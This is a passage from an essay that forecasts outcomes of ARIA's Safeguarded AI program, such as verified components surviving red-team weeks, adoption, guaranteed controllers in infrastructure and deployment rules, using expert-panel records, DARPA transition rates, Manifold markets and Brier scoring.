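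For the panel on capturing and storing carbon dioxide from coal plants, for example, the main uncertainty was how much the technology would add to the cost of electricity. Each panelist estimated the chance that the increase in 2012 would be under 10%, 10–20%, 20–30% or over 30%. For each of these results, the panelist then estimated the chances for 2017, and so on to 2022. The panel also put the chance that the public and regulators would allow large-scale storage at 66% without the program and 77% with it.

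The panel's forecast was very different from the Energy Department's:

| Expected increase in the cost of electricity, around 2017 | With the program | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 10% | 57% | 47 points |
| Expert panel, assuming a carbon tax of $100 a ton | 24% | 28% | 4 points |

The panel thought the department was too optimistic about its own research and too pessimistic about what companies would do without it. It also warned that the department's ambitious targets had distorted its analysis, because analysts seemed to feel they had to show ways of meeting the targets. A funder's forecasts of its own program and of the world without it therefore both deserve skepticism.

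Expert panels aren't very consistent either. An earlier panel valued the same program at $35bn. This one valued it at $3.5bn, mainly because it paid more attention to rival technologies and to what would happen without the program. Nobody can properly score the panel's cost forecasts, because the panel assumed a carbon tax starting in 2012 that the United States never imposed.

Several of the six panels thought their program had very little chance of meeting its technical goals on schedule. The National Research Council added that a program can often produce large benefits even if it achieves less than it promised or takes longer. Forecasters should therefore ask about a lesser result as well as the official goal. The National Academies had told an earlier round of panels to estimate the chance of meeting a program's goals separately from the chance of success in the market, which is good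 advice for guaranteed-safety programs too.

#### Experts and trends

Experts often make the opposite mistake about whole technologies and expect too little progress. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts of energy costs from various past dates against actual costs in 2019. Statistical models came closer than experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though their past record was worse. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half of what a survey five years earlier had predicted.

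These results are compatible with those of the energy panels. A technology can improve faster than experts expect because many companies and countries are working on it, while a single program misses its deadline because it depends on particular people, customers and regulators. For guaranteed-safety programs, it is probably best to use recent trends to forecast AI's ability to write proofs, and the slower record of past programs to forecast adoption.

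### Public questions on Safeguarded AI

There are few public forecasts about Safeguarded AI, and those on Manifold are too small to rely on. Each had at most ten traders, and their estimates moved a great deal:

- Traders on Manifold at first gave a 66% chance that a gatekeeper would be in real use by the end of 2025. The estimate later fell to 15%, and ARIA has announced no such use.
- Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published* asked about a much easier result, since toy examples counted. It had a deadline of mid-2025. Manifold showed 88% early on and 1% just after the deadline.
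- Manifold's *Will TA2 funding be solicited in 2025?* asked whether ARIA would invite applications for its machine-learning award that year. The estimate stood at 23% at one point. ARIA did invite them, although it canceled the award before choosing a winner.

If no proof of concept appeared, as the final forecast of 1% implies, the early forecast of 88% earned a Brier score of 0.77, three times as bad as a forecast of 50%. But only three people had traded by then, so the score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Metaculus, a larger forecasting website, seems to have no question about the program. Nobody seems to have opened a public question about the program's new goals for 2027 either, though ARIA or anyone else could do so at almost no cost.

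### Four forecasts

The estimates in the table are all judgments as of early December 2026. The single number is for scoring, because a Brier score can't be computed from a range.

| Question | Range | Single number | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A production-grade component with published proofs withstands independent attack by the end of 2027 | 60–80% | 70% | ARIA publishes the attack results |
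| An outside organization runs one of the program's components in production by the end of 2028 | 30–50% | 40% | How far the projects' chances of adoption depend on one another |
| A learned controller with a quantified guarantee runs in critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 | 2–15% | 7% | An operator and its regulator agree to a live trial |
| A government or leading AI company makes such guarantees a condition of deployment by the end of 2032 | 2–10% | 5% | How broad the rule has to be |

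#### A component that survives attack

ARIA asks for "production-grade" software without defining the term, so the question needs its own test. A reasonable one is whether the component can replace, or work alongside, a product people already use. The component passes if the red team spends a full attack week on it without breaking a property its builders claimed to have proved. An attack that exploits something explicitly assumed in the proof, such as secure hardware, doesn't count as a failure here, though it could under a stricter question.

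The famous precedents give a starting range of 57% to 80%, depending on how many forgotten failures the forecaster adds. The details of the program allow a closer estimate:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| At least one team finishes a production-grade component and publishes its proofs | 90% | 95% |
| At least one such component survives its attack week | 90% | 95% |
| Outsiders can confirm this by the end of 2027 | 75% | 90% |
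| All three | 61% | 81% |

The estimate for finishing is high because AI is now so good at writing proofs, and because ARIA is funding eight projects that can each try several targets. Many attempts also make it more likely that at least one component survives. If each project had only a 30% chance of ever producing a component that survived, and the projects were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. They aren't fully independent, since a single red team attacks them all and better AI will help that team too, but one week is a short time to break a system.

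Publication is the step most likely to fail, because ARIA didn't promise in its call to release the attack reports. If ARIA published several at the workshop planned for February 2027, including at least one clear survival, the answer would almost certainly be yes. If it published none by the end of the program, the answer would be no, even if the technical result were excellent.

#### A component in outside use

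For this question, an outside organization is one that ARIA doesn't fund and that no member of the building team controls. It must say publicly that it relies on the component in its normal operations, not just in a trial.

A forecast can start from two DARPA transition rates, 67% for its 1991 programs and a projected 33% for the Technology Reinvestment Project. But about 60% of DARPA's transitions in the 1990s went straight into military purchasing, a route that ARIA lacks. Counting only the other 40% lowers the rates to 27% and 13%.

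As a rough guess, each of the eight projects could have a chance in that range. They have only 13 months after the program ends to find a user, which makes adoption harder than it was for DARPA's programs, where it could take up to a decade. But software is much easier to adopt than a weapon, since a user can install it. If the projects were independent, the chance that at least one found a user would be between 67% and 92%. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 13% to 27%. A range of 35% to 60% is a reasonable compromise. Allowing for an 85% chance that the user says so publicly lowers it to about 30% to 50%.

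ARIA's funding terms give teams some incentive to hurry. If a team hasn't taken steps toward selling or deploying its verified system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. For projects that finish in November 2027, those 12 months end a month before the forecast's deadline. But a business plan alone could count as a step toward deployment, and releasing the software openly doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

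The estimate also depends on who counts as a user. If any small company qualified, it should rise to perhaps 70%. If the user had to operate a power grid, water system or other critical infrastructure, 10% would be more realistic, given how slowly HACMS's methods reached large military customers.

#### A guaranteed controller in infrastructure

Here the work can come from anyone, not only ARIA's teams. By the end of 2030, a machine-learned controller must be directing physical equipment in regular service on a power, water, transport or similar network. Its operator or supplier must have published a proven upper limit on the probability of a stated kind of failure, and the world model the proof relies on.

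No earlier program provides a success to count. Treating TrojAI and ARIA's canceled machine-learning award as two failures gives 25% with a uniform prior, but almost all of that comes from the imaginary cases. The more skeptical formula gives 8%. Breaking the outcome into steps gives a similar result:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves a useful limit for a learned controller of realistic size | 60% | 80% |
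| An operator and its regulator then agree to a live trial | 25% | 45% |
| The controller moves from trial to regular service by the end of 2030 | 30% | 60% |
| The guarantee and its world model become public | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 2% | 15% |

The proof is the step most likely to succeed, because AI is improving quickly and engineers can make the task easier by adding a backup controller. But Ammann says it is an open question how fast these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other engineering fields, and ARIA has dropped the funding call for physical demonstrations.

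Adoption is likely to be much slower. The US Air Force agreed to apply HACMS's tools to the Reaper drone eight years after that program ended, even though HACMS had already flown a helicopter. In this case, only four years remain and the demonstration doesn't exist yet.

The forecast is most sensitive to the assumption about a live trial, because a grid operator gains little from being first and could cause a blackout. If a large operator announced a trial tomorrow, the range would rise to between 9% and 34%. Broadening the question to allow small, simple networks, such as a single building's power supply, would also raise the estimate, possibly above 50%, because they are much easier to model.

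#### Guarantees as a condition of deployment

A yes answer to this question requires a binding rule, in force by the end of 2032, that forbids using a general-purpose AI system for some named purpose unless a proof limits the probability that its actions cause harm. The rule could come from a national government, the European Union or one of the five companies with the most capable models.

| Step | Low | High |
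|---|---|---|
| By about 2030, a guarantee of this kind works convincingly in real use | 20% | 40% |
| A government or leading company then decides to require one | 15% | 35% |
| The rule is binding and in force by the end of 2032 | 50% | 70% |
| All three | 2% | 10% |

A convincing example is more likely here than in the previous forecast because it needn't involve infrastructure. One of ARIA's new aims is to contain AI agents, and a verified gatekeeper for software agents would count if it limited what they could do and that limit demonstrably prevented harm.

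The decision to require guarantees is less likely. Dalrymple once hoped for timely international consensus on gatekeepers, but even Ammann now considers that less likely than it used to be. A single government or company could adopt a rule more easily than all of them could agree on one, but a company that acted alone might lose customers to rivals that didn't require guarantees. A regulator would also need a way to confirm that a proof describes the system a company is actually running, and Ammann lists this among the program's unsolved problems.

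The forecast depends most on how broad the rule must be. Amazon already rechecks the proofs for its encryption software automatically when the code changes, and a company could require the same for AI-written changes to one important program without solving any of the harder problems. A reasonable estimate would be well above 50% if such a narrow rule counts, but less than 1% if the rule must require proofs for every use of a powerful AI model.

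### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a component survives its attack but the other three events don't happen. Using the single numbers in the table, the average Brier score would be

(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.07² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.06.

If none of the four events happened, the score would be 0.16. Both scores are better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, mainly because two of the questions concern unlikely events. Four answers are too few to judge a forecaster, and the last won't arrive until 2032.

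The program's eight-week cycles could provide much faster practice at forecasting. If all eight projects started on time and each faced three attacks before the February workshop, there would be 24 results by then. Before each attack week, ARIA could ask its staff, the builders and a few outsiders to estimate the chance that each component will survive. By the end of 2027, it would know whose forecasts to trust when it chooses its next program.
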